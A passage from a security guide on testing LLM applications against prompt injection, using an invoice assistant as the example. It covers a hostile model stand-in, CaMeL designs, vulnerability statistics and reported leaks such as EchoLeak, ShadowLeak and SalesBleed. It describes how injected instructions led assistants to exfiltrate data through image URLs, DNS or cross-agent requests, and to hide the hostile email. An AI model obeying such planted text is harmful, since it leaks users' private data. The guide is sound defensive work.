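While the assistant processes supplier A's invoice, the stand-in requests supplier B's prices, requests the whole supplier table, tries to change A's bank account and addresses a letter to a stranger. The program should reject all four actions. It should also identify the supplier from a verified sender address instead of from the model's answer. Otherwise, malicious input could make the model name supplier B, and the program would return B's records.

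He and colleagues warn that restricting a model to approved tools doesn't stop an attacker from misusing those tools. The assistant has to be able to write to supplier A, so a deceived model can always send A a misleading letter. The tester should list the remaining harms so that the company can decide whether to accept them or have a person check for them.

#### Confirmation steps

He and colleagues also point out that tired or inattentive reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and the Anthropic study of programmers found the same weakness. The tester can at least check that the clerk sees what action is being requested. In this test, the stand-in requests a change of bank account but describes it as a corrected telephone number. The confirmation screen should show the old and new account numbers, taken from the tool call rather than the model's description.

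Each approval should cover one exact action. To test this, the stand-in changes the account number after the clerk has approved the request, and also tries to use one approval twice. The program should refuse the changed request and the second use of the approval. To measure how carefully clerks check requests, the company can occasionally insert a plainly wrong one into a test copy of the system and count how often clerks refuse it.

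#### Outgoing connections

For this test, the stand-in puts a canary wherever data might leave, including an image address, a link in the draft, an e-mail recipient and any web address in a tool call. The tester opens the draft in the clerk's browser and clicks the link. The canary should not reach any address outside the company's approved list.

The log for this test should come from the network, because the application's own log may omit connections made by a library or the browser. The tester also needs to check the approved list for any website where anyone can create an account and read what others send there, because an attacker can collect the data from such a site.

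### Designs that separate control from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, limits what a deceived model can do by fixing the plan before any model reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces CaMeL's structure to an idea Willison published in 2023. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that makes the necessary tool calls. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted documents and returns values to that program, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

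In the invoice assistant, the program would extract three values from the invoice, look up the supplier, compare the amounts and draft a reply. An injected instruction to send out the price list couldn't add a step, because the privileged model never reads the invoice. A policy could also require that the recipient's address come from the supplier database, so that the quarantined model couldn't supply a different one. But CaMeL doesn't ensure that the three values are correct, and the database look-up still needs a parameterised query.

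#### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. However, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues later tested five models on 112 tasks that require several agents to work together (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

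Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write code to handle tool results that it never sees. The researchers had to add an exact description of every tool's output before CaMeL could do reasonably well. Models that were better at programming handled this better, which suggests that the difficulty will continue to decrease.

The invoice assistant could avoid much of this overhead. It does nearly the same work for every invoice, so the developer can write the plan once, by hand, and use a model only to extract the values and word the reply. A general office assistant has to plan each new request, so its developer can't write the plan in advance.

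The same study measured security in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacked tasks for each model. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of tasks without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. Two older models account for nearly all of this improvement. Without CaMeL, attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded in only 1.5 percent of tasks against Fable 5. Because the study used a fixed set of attacks, its results are weak evidence of how much CaMeL would help a strong model against an adaptive attacker. The better argument for CaMeL is that its interpreter protects against added steps even when the model doesn't resist the attack.

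#### Where the protection ends

That protection can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. The summary included a hostile instruction from the database, and the first agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added an e-mail to an outsider, even though every agent had followed its own rules.

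Their remedy gives each agent two separate inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter does not put anything from a tool into the instructions. No attack succeeded in their tests of this version. Its task completion rate was 3.2 points lower on average than ordinary CaMeL's, and about 0.9 points lower with the two strongest models.

An attacker may also influence which part of a fixed plan runs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans contain many branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie pop-up. An advertisement disguised as one could make the agent follow the branch for closing it and click through to the attacker's site. The system retained at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models, so the design loses much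 more performance when a planner has to prepare for everything a screen might show.

The invoice assistant has a similar branch if its plan approves an invoice when the amount matches the records and queries it otherwise. The program should compare the two amounts itself. If the quarantined model does the comparison, a hostile invoice can change the result and so determine whether it is approved.

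Blocking an action can itself reveal information. If a policy stops the program only when a secret has a certain value, a supplier who receives no reply learns one fact about the secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most systems of this kind allow one yes-or-no answer to leak per run. A supplier could collect many answers by sending many invoices.

To test a design like CaMeL, the tester can replace the quarantined model with the hostile stand-in and compare the tool calls with the plan. Every call should be in the plan, whatever values the stand-in returns. The tester should repeat this test with every agent that receives another agent's output.

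The tester also needs to check that the work gets done. *CaMeLoT* points out that CaMeL's policies apply to individual moments and can't easily express a requirement that something eventually happen. If a hostile invoice makes the program stop without an error, it might break no policy and still leave a supplier unpaid. After each run, the tester should therefore confirm that every invoice led to either a reply or an entry in the clerk's queue.

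## Why this code needs the same review as other third-party libraries

Most of the code that handles an invoice in the invoice assistant comes from downloaded libraries, and each relies on further libraries that the developer may never have heard of. Careful companies review such code before they use it and update it when someone finds a flaw. The case for treating the code around a language model in the same way depends on four claims:

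1. Outsiders' data reaches these libraries.
2. Most of their flaws are of types that security engineers already know.
3. An attacker can exploit most of the flaws without involving the model.
4. A model that sits between an attacker and a library does not reliably block hostile data.

### Who can send data to each library

Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds of attacker. One kind controls material that the application will read later, such as web pages, PDFs and e-mails. A dishonest supplier is one example. Data from outsiders reaches the PDF parser, the cleaning step, the template and the tokenizer.

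The risk from untrusted input is less obvious in code that handles the model. Ma, Rong and colleagues describe a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library (CVE-2024-11394) that let a crafted model file run code on the computer that loaded it. No invoice can reach this code, but a developer who tries a model from an unknown publisher is also opening a stranger's file. A reviewer should therefore record which inputs each library receives and who can influence them. The reviewer can also use that record to help judge which security advisories are urgent.

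### What 295 security advisories describe

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* provides the most direct evidence about types of flaw. It reports 295 entries in GitHub's advisory database, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that contained words such as "llm", "openai" or "langchain". Most advisories carry one or more CWE labels, which identify types of weakness. The table gives the ten most frequent labels.

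| Type of weakness | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| Code injection (CWE-94) | 24 |
| Command injection (CWE-77) | 22 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | 22 |
| Injection of operating-system commands (CWE-78) | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting, which runs a script in someone's browser (CWE-79) | 19 |
| Path traversal, which reaches files outside the permitted folder (CWE-22) | 18 |
| Slow regular expressions (CWE-1333) | 14 |
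| Allocation of resources without a limit (CWE-770) | 12 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources (CWE-400) | 11 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 11 |

All ten weakness types are older than LLM applications, and the researchers found no new class of weakness in the code. The full set of advisories contains 99 different CWEs. Code injection is the most common but accounts for at most 8 percent of the advisories, so a reviewer who looked only for code injection would miss most of the flaws.

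No new class of weakness appeared partly because a CWE describes the fault in the code. A program that runs untrusted text gets the same CWE whether the text came from a web form or through a model. To record the route as well, two of the researchers independently labelled a random sample of 100 advisories with the ten risk categories for LLM applications published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.76 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

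Of the 100 advisories, 44 involved supply chain risk, 20 involved excessive agency (a model with more power to act than is safe) and 18 involved prompt injection. Disclosure of sensitive information and unlimited use of resources were each involved in 17, and unsafe handling of the model's output in 12.

OWASP's supply chain category covers risks from any model, data set, tool or library that an application depends on. GitHub's advisories are about packages that other programs install, so many of them fit the category almost by definition. The 44 percent therefore does not mean that someone had tampered with 44 packages.

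Thirty-seven advisories carried more than one label. The paper's introduction describes these as combining prompt manipulation, weak output handling and the authority to act, but its detailed counts show all three together in only 7. Pairs were more common. For example, 10 of the 18 prompt injection advisories also involved unsafe output handling.

These newer risk categories involve old weaknesses. The advisories on excessive agency were most often labeled command injection. The damage happens where a program builds a command from text, and programmers have known how to do that safely for decades.

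### How many flaws need the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues found that only 41 of 2,888 published vulnerabilities needed the model. In an earlier and quite different collection that they also checked, only 11 of 1,229 did.

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) assembled that collection for *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*. They gathered 3,859 applications from Hugging Face, which hosts programs as well as models, as they stood on 18 July 2025. They read each application's list of libraries, then looked up the libraries those depend on, and repeated this until they found no more. This produced 8,862 libraries, which they compared with public vulnerability databases to find the 1,229 CVEs.

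The three collections give very different shares of flaws that involve the model.

| Study | Collection | Flaws that involve the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ma, Quan and colleagues | 1,229 CVEs in libraries that applications use | 11 (0.9 percent) |
| Ma, Rong and colleagues | 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 components | 41 (1.4 percent) |
| The same study | The 116 of these that are relevant to LLM systems | 41 (35 percent) |
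| *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* | 100 hand-labelled advisories | 18 with the prompt injection label |

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. The larger collections include every published flaw in general-purpose software such as image libraries, where a model is rarely involved. The researchers had already judged the 116 flaws relevant to LLM systems. The last row uses a looser test, since an attack labeled as prompt injection may still be possible without a model. Ma, Rong and colleagues also left out cases without enough evidence, so 41 may be slightly low. Even so, most of the flaws in every row can be exploited without the model.

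#### Known flaws that developers had not fixed

Of the 3,859 applications in the supply chain study, 49 percent depended on at least one library with a known vulnerability. About 70 percent of those applications had at least one vulnerable library that already had a fixed version available.

Fixes existed for 1,152 of the 1,229 flaws, or 94 percent. The other 30 percent of affected applications had no fixed version to move to, which suggests that some of the 77 unfixed flaws were in widely used libraries. Pillow had 36 critical flaws, more than any other library. It is often used to open images in Python, and the invoice assistant might use it for photographs of receipts.

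These figures overstate the danger to the applications themselves. An application may never call the faulty function, or may call it only on its own files, and the researchers did not try to attack any of the applications. Many are also small demonstrations. Almost two-thirds had no more than 50 likes, and the collection includes image generators and background removers as well as chatbots. A company probably maintains its invoice system better. But the study covers only the libraries that developers listed, so it also misses some software, such as separately installed copies of Ghostscript.

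### Why the model is a poor barrier

A developer might still hope that the model protects the components that receive its output, because the supplier can't write to the database directly and a well-trained model may refuse to produce a destructive command.

The model sometimes blocks an attack, but attackers would need no prompt injection to exploit more than half of the flaws that AgentFuzz found. Hostile data can also look ordinary, like a supplier's name that contains SQL punctuation, so nothing in it would trigger a refusal.

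David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out that an attacker can also rephrase a blocked request in endless ways. How much the model lowers the chance of an attack therefore depends on the attacker's skill and persistence and on the model's version. A reviewer can't rely on that reduction, so it is safest to assume that anything a supplier writes can come out of the model unchanged.

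### Known types in a more dangerous mix

The flaws that need the model are unusually severe, even though none belongs to a new class of weakness, because so many of them are injection weaknesses. These are old and often severe, and they make up about two-thirds of the 41 flaws but a much smaller share of vulnerabilities in general.

As a rough comparison, about 20 percent of the 295 advisories were critical, compared with 51.2 percent of the 41 flaws. With only 41 flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval for their critical share is wide, from about 36 to 66 percent, but even the lower end is well above 20. Ma, Rong and colleagues give two conflicting gaps between the 41 and other flaws in LLM software, 15.5 and 28.8 percentage points, and the difference between the 41 and the advisories is closer to the larger one.

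A severity score doesn't measure how often a particular model would comply with an attack. If the model usually resists, a critical flaw may be harder to exploit than its score suggests, but the company may lose that protection when it switches to another model.

Output-handling code therefore needs the same kind of review as the other libraries, but it needs more of the reviewer's time. The flaws are also fairly easy to locate. Ma, Rong and colleagues examined every code block that developers changed to fix the 41 flaws, and found all of them at the boundary between the model and the rest of the program.

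### What the records leave out

The researchers selected advisories by keyword, which brought in some that don't belong. After reading the documentation of all 133 affected packages, they judged that 33 had little to do with LLMs. The table of weaknesses above still includes the advisories for those packages, which make up 35 of the 295. The hand-labelled sample excludes them and shows much the same pattern, with command injection, operating-system command injection, unsafe deserialization and code injection as the leading types.

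A keyword search also misses advisories that don't mention LLMs. A flaw in a PDF library affects the invoice assistant as much as any other program that uses the library, but its advisory may not contain the word "model". Including such advisories would raise the share of ordinary flaws, so their omission does not weaken the case for ordinary review.

A more serious limit is that advisories record only faults that someone can repair in a published package. None of the 100 hand-labelled advisories concerned leaked system prompts, yet most of the public applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked theirs. The 18 percent for prompt injection is a share of published reports, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers use prompt injection or succeed with it.

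An advisory's structured fields cover the package, the affected versions, the severity and the type of weakness, but not whether a model was involved. A company therefore can't filter its alerts for flaws that an invoice could trigger through the model, and has to work out for itself how one could reach the vulnerable code.

### Attacks that a library review cannot find

Even if every library in the invoice assistant is up to date and free of known flaws, a supplier can still write a sentence that makes the model describe a disputed amount as agreed. The parser, the template and the web page all work as their developers intended, so no advisory will appear and no update will stop the attack.

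Security staff could therefore object that ordinary review looks for the wrong thing. They would be right about what it misses. David C similarly argues that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, so a company has to manage it through the application's design and operation. If the company can't accept the remaining risk, an LLM may be the wrong tool. David C also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning.

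This code still needs the ordinary review, because a malformed PDF could take over the parser even if the model resisted every injection.

According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites but few were protected. Safer defaults made these attacks rare only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. David C warns that companies may repeat this pattern as they add generative AI to most of their applications.

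### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework, a list of practices for software of any kind. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to AI. They write that AI systems "inherit much of the same risk as any other digital system" and also blur the usual boundary between code and data. Their advice covers building a model into other software, but not running the finished application. They treat human-written and AI-generated code alike because they hold that developers should check all of it before use.

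NIST is revising the general framework. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft for public comment, adds a practice on reliable updates. NIST planned to finish this version by 31 March 2026, but its *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* page, last updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as final.

NIST is preparing more specific guidance by adapting its catalogue of security controls to several uses of AI, including LLM assistants and agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page explains that the project changed its name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". So far, the page offers only an outline for predictive AI, which is a different use, and NIST (2026) expects to complete the series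 in 2027. For now, the invoice assistant's developer has to combine the general framework with separate advice on prompt injection, such as David C's.

### What the review consists of

#### An inventory of components

A company can't respond to an advisory if it doesn't know it uses the library. Booth, Ogata and colleagues recommend keeping a software bill of materials, which lists every component and its origin, and updating it whenever a component changes. The list has to include indirect dependencies. In the supply chain study, almost half the chains of libraries were seven levels deep, so a list of only the libraries the developer chose would leave out most of the libraries in those chains.

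For the invoice assistant, the inventory should also cover the model, tokenizer files, prompt templates and model server. A model's origins can be hard to trace. Ma, Quan and colleagues found that 42.8 percent of the models that applications used directly were modified versions of other models. They also found no equivalent of the CVE system for recording flaws in models. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues advise organisations to document whatever their secure development practices can't cover.

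The review should cover how the application will use each component, and the developer should repeat it if that use changes. A PDF library that was safe enough for the company's own reports needs another review before it opens attachments from strangers.

#### Pinned versions and advisories

Pinning means specifying the exact version of each library, so every installation gets the code the company tested. It prevents a new release, whether faulty or malicious, from entering the application unnoticed. The developer should also check the digital signature or fingerprint of each download, because someone could alter the file without changing its version number.

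Pinning also preserves old flaws. A company that pins its libraries and then forgets about them will end up running vulnerable code years after a fix came out. It therefore needs a program that compares its inventory with new advisories every day, and a person who decides what to do about each match. Booth, Ogata and colleagues also recommend checking whether each library still has active maintainers and whether its ownership has changed, since a new owner could add malicious code to a trusted package.

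#### Updates and least privilege

An update is urgent if it fixes a flaw that a crafted PDF can trigger. It can wait for the next regular release if only a model file can trigger the flaw and the company loads one trusted model.

About a fifth of the flaws in the GitHub advisories had no fix when the researchers collected their data. In such cases, the company can switch off the affected feature, replace the library or restrict its access. Restrictions are more useful if they are in place before the advisory appears, which is a good reason to give every component only the access it needs from the start. An account that can read supplier records but not change them limits the damage from both an SQL flaw and a successful prompt injection.

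#### Tests before an upgrade

An update can introduce new faults, so the developer should first run the tests from the earlier sections on a copy of the application. These include the attacks that once succeeded, the recorded model outputs and the malformed PDFs. Booth, Ogata and colleagues recommend adding a test for every reported vulnerability, to make sure it doesn't return, and testing the functions that depend on third-party code.

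When the PDF library is updated, the developer can also run the old and new versions on last month's invoices and compare the names, amounts and account numbers they extract. A person needs to check any difference, because a change in how the library reads text could redirect a payment without causing an error. If the update fixes a flaw that strangers can already exploit, the company can run the quick tests the same day, install the update and do the long fuzzing run afterwards.

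Booth, Ogata and colleagues also advise releasing updates in stages. They recommend keeping a way to return to the previous version, while preventing anyone from restoring a vulnerable version without authorisation. The invoice assistant could process a tenth of the invoices with the new library before using it for the rest. If the new version fails and the old one has a serious flaw, the company should send PDFs to the clerk until a working version is ready.

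## Failures reported in deployed applications

Commercial products have had the weaknesses that the tests above are designed to detect. The best-documented cases come from security researchers, who attack a product, report the flaw to its maker and later publish their findings. Criminals have also begun to plant hostile instructions on websites, but there is much less evidence that their attacks work.

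### Leaks that researchers demonstrated

#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's e-mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw (CVE-2025-32711) that let an outsider steal data by e-mailing an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could fetch the hostile e-mail along with internal files and follow the e-mail's instructions. It could then put private details in the web address of an image, and the details went to the attacker when the employee's device automatically loaded the image.

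Aim Labs, the research team at the security firm Aim Security, demonstrated the attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers didn't need to install anything. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Three safeguards had failed: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for external links, and a list of approved image addresses. The hostile e-mail read like an ordinary business request, so testing the classifier on a fixed set of familiar attack phrases could have overstated how well it worked. A test in which the attacker adapted to the classifier could have exposed this weakness.

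The other two faults were in output-handling code. The earlier test of outgoing connections could have found them without any injection if the hostile stand-in for the model wrote outside addresses in every format the page accepts. A review of the approved list might also have found the last gap, a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other addresses.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of leaks that had already appeared in a dozen products. EchoLeak, however, didn't require the victim to click on anything.

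#### ChatGPT's Deep Research

Deep Research is a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in an e-mail make Deep Research search the inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's website. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after the first report.

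A canary in the inbox could have revealed this leak, but the request came from the research service's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or the company's own monitoring. For a hosted assistant, the tester should therefore set up the outside website used in the test and check which requests reach it.

#### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies run agents on their customer records. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security firm Zenity planted instructions through a public web form that sales teams use to collect enquiries. An agent that later processed the enquiry could leak company names, deal sizes and other customer data. Zenity reported the flaws, which it called SalesBleed, in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing them on 18 August.

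The data left through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. This route bypassed Salesforce's control for removing untrusted links.

Salesforce had relied on that kind of control to stop an earlier leak through the same type of form. According to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, Noma Security reported the earlier leak in July 2025, and by 8 September Salesforce had stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. If a tester had replayed the 2025 attack after that fix, it would probably have failed, giving a reassuring result. A better test would have replaced the model with a hostile stand-in that tried every way of sending data out, including DNS look-ups.

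#### Grok and Claude for Chrome

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that the AI assistant Grok could leak a user's chats to an attacker's address when the user asked it to summarise a hostile web page. Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa developed the attack. Grok's maker learned of the flaw in June 2026, but Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared in August. A canary planted in a chat could have revealed the leak.

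The same article mentions an attack that week in which Microsoft 365 Copilot leaked a password. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak more than a year earlier, but that fix evidently did not block every way of extracting data from Copilot.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, starts some built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click came from the user. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security exploited this flaw from another browser extension in July 2026 to make Claude read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The user would not have seen a permission request if Claude was in a mode that let it act without asking.

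A prompt injection test would miss this fault because the attacker doesn't have to trick the model with any text. A test of the confirmation step could catch it by having a program imitate the user's click and checking that nothing happens. The equivalent test for the invoice assistant would check whether another program on the clerk's computer can approve a change of bank account.

### Hostile text on the live web

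These demonstrations show that products could leak data, but not how often criminals try to make them do so. Researchers can look for attempts on public web pages, where anyone can leave text for AI systems to read.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found 27,860 matches and kept 12,075 after manual review. Many web pages use such phrases to explain prompt injection.

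The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million. They came from 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample (a host is roughly one website), or about 11 in every million. The researchers found another 3,312 injections by searching two catalogues of internet-connected computers. They searched these catalogues only for suspicious text, so the extra cases help to show what injections are for, but not how common they are.

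| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replacing the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

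Some injections have more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total of 15,387. Only 13 were attempts to steal data, and 9 of those were requests for the system prompt. Most of the text came from the websites' own operators, many of whom seem to have wanted to keep AI systems away from their pages.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 percent of runs with plain text, 1.1 percent with the page's HTML, and 0.2 percent with the server's complete response. Part of the difference arises because models can tell from HTML that text is hidden. The longer formats also exceeded some models' input limits, which caused errors in 20 to 26 percent of runs.

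The plain-text result is the most relevant to the invoice assistant, whose PDF parser discards most of the formatting. However, the injections were fixed text written without knowledge of the target systems, so an attacker who can practise on an imitation of the assistant should do better.

#### Signs of criminal interest

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google report similar results from the same public archive. They found pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and one appeared to be a website owner's experiment. Attackers had not yet adopted the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

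Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but did not report the number of cases. An increase from 25 to 33 cases and one from 2,500 to 3,300 would both be 32 percent, but the smaller increase could easily be due to chance.

Other searches found attempts to steal money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes pages found by the security firm Forcepoint that were written to make AI agents send payments through PayPal or Stripe. Some pages on different sites used the same templates, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

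*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security firm, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). These findings are good evidence that criminals are interested in the technique, but they don't show that any agent made a payment.

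#### What web searches miss

The web searches also cover few of the channels the researchers used for their attacks. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used e-mail, and SalesBleed used a form whose contents go into a private database. Public archives don't contain private e-mails, form entries like these, or invoices sent to one company.

Searching for known phrases is also more likely to find clumsy attacks. The EchoLeak e-mail avoided the usual wording, so a search like this might have missed it even if it had been on a public page. Khodayari and colleagues add that a website can show hostile text only to certain AI agents and harmless text to everyone else. They therefore treat their figures as a lower limit.

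### The OWASP Top 10 for 2026

OWASP's earlier lists of the main risks to LLM applications relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, published in August, OWASP also used 7,714 incident records. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers assigned a category to 6,639 of the records, or 86 percent, and the rest had too little detail to categorize.

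OWASP based three-quarters of the final ranking on practitioners' votes and one-quarter on the incident data, so that one unusual year of imperfect data could not override the votes. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the old and new positions.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
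| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data. OWASP uses "misinformation" for any false or misleading output that seems credible enough to affect a decision, so an invoice total that the model misread would count.

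OWASP can't have applied the weights to rank positions alone. A risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incident data would have a weighted average position of 3.5, behind a risk that came second in both, which would average 2. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. OWASP therefore presumably combined scores that reflect how far apart the risks were, or made a further adjustment.

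Improper output handling fell the furthest, to tenth place, but this doesn't show that output-handling code has become safer. Its rank also depends on how the other nine risks moved, and three-quarters of the result reflects practitioners' concerns. OWASP also widened the category to include programs that automatically load external images and other content named in a model's output. EchoLeak used this route, so developers who give output handling less attention because of its rank could overlook a proven way for data to leak.

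The 7,714 records are not a count of break-ins, although OWASP (2026) calls them "real-world incidents" in its announcement of the list. An entry in a vulnerability database usually describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and often nobody has exploited it outside a test.

### Why so few records mention prompt injection

OWASP attributes the small number of prompt injection records to successful defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Invicti goes further and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

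Some evidence supports this. The newest models are much harder to inject than those of 2023, and many products also have filters and permission checks. But researchers keep getting past the defences of large companies, and participants in the Gray Swan competitions succeeded against every model. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that attackers were improving faster than models were learning to detect them. If he is right, better models alone are unlikely to explain the low count, although restrictions outside the models could still be preventing harm.

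OWASP's explanation is also hard to test with its own data. OWASP treats the high count for misinformation as a sign of danger, but the low count for prompt injection as a sign of good defence. By that reasoning, no incident count could be evidence that prompt injection is a smaller problem than practitioners think. To support its explanation, OWASP would need to compare similar applications with and without defences, or count the attacks that defences stopped.

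#### Few attacks

Perhaps few criminals have tried prompt injection because stolen passwords and ordinary fraud are easier. The web searches found little serious theft, which fits this explanation. The searches are less informative about 2026, when more agents could make payments, and they don't cover e-mail.

A lack of criminal attackers also can't fully explain a lack of vulnerability reports, because researchers found the flaws in Copilot, Agentforce and Grok without waiting for criminals to use them. The number of reports depends on how many people look for flaws, which products they are allowed to test and whether the maker publishes the results. A company that repairs its own servers has less reason to issue a public notice, because its customers have nothing to update.

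#### Poor detection

Successful attacks can also go unnoticed. The EchoLeak e-mail included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, and the victim might have seen at most a broken picture. Microsoft could search its own server logs for signs of an attack, but most customers couldn't. ShadowLeak could have left no trace on the customer's side.

An attack that only changes an answer is even harder to recognise. Suppose hidden text in a PDF invoice makes the assistant tell the clerk that a disputed amount matches the records. If the clerk later finds the error, it will look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Whoever reports it may call it misinformation unless they inspect the PDF and find the hidden text. Some prompt injections could therefore be recorded as misinformation, although nobody has measured how often this happens.

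#### Classification by consequence

OWASP's categories overlap because some describe a cause and others a result. If a malicious invoice makes the assistant leak another supplier's prices through an image URL, the cause is prompt injection and the result is disclosure of sensitive information. Improper output handling lets the data out, and excessive agency may have given the model access to the prices. A database that allows only one label per incident will lose most of this information.

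An incident's label can obscure its cause, as with EchoLeak. Its public record at GCVE, a vulnerability database, links to a Microsoft notice titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", so someone sorting incidents by title would count it as a disclosure. The record also lists CWE-74, a general weakness type for injection that covers much more than language models.

Prompt injection ranked third among the 100 hand-labelled GitHub advisories from the previous section, but more than half of its cases were also labelled as unsafe output handling, so a system with one label per record could have put them in another category. The difference in rank may also have other causes, because the advisories cover only open-source packages, while OWASP's records come from more varied sources.

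Of these explanations, misclassification has the most direct evidence, and poor detection probably adds to it. Good defence and a shortage of attackers may also contribute, but the incident data can't separate them. OWASP could check the effect of labelling with fairly little work by having people relabel a random sample of 400 records, giving each record as many categories as it needs. If 18 percent involved prompt injection, as in the GitHub sample, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

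### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Even with perfect labels, incident databases would not give an attack success rate, because they rarely record failed attacks. The number of records also depends on how many successful attacks someone notices, reports and classifies correctly. Two different situations can therefore produce the same count, as these invented figures show.

| | Few attacks, good records | Many attacks, poor records |
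|---|---|---|
| Attacks tried | 200 | 100,000 |
| Attack success rate per attempt | 50 percent | 1 percent |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share recorded as prompt injection | 20 percent | 2 percent |
| Incidents in the database | 20 | 20 |

The second situation has ten times as many successful attacks, although each attempt is far less likely to work. Someone who saw only the 20 records could not tell which situation was real.

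A company deciding whether to use an invoice assistant also needs to know what share of such assistants suffer a successful attack in a year, which requires knowing how many are in use. Twenty affected assistants would be 2 percent of 1,000 but only 0.002 percent of a million. Similarly, a rise in incidents doesn't necessarily mean that each application is at greater risk. If recorded incidents double while the number of applications triples, incidents per application fall by a third.

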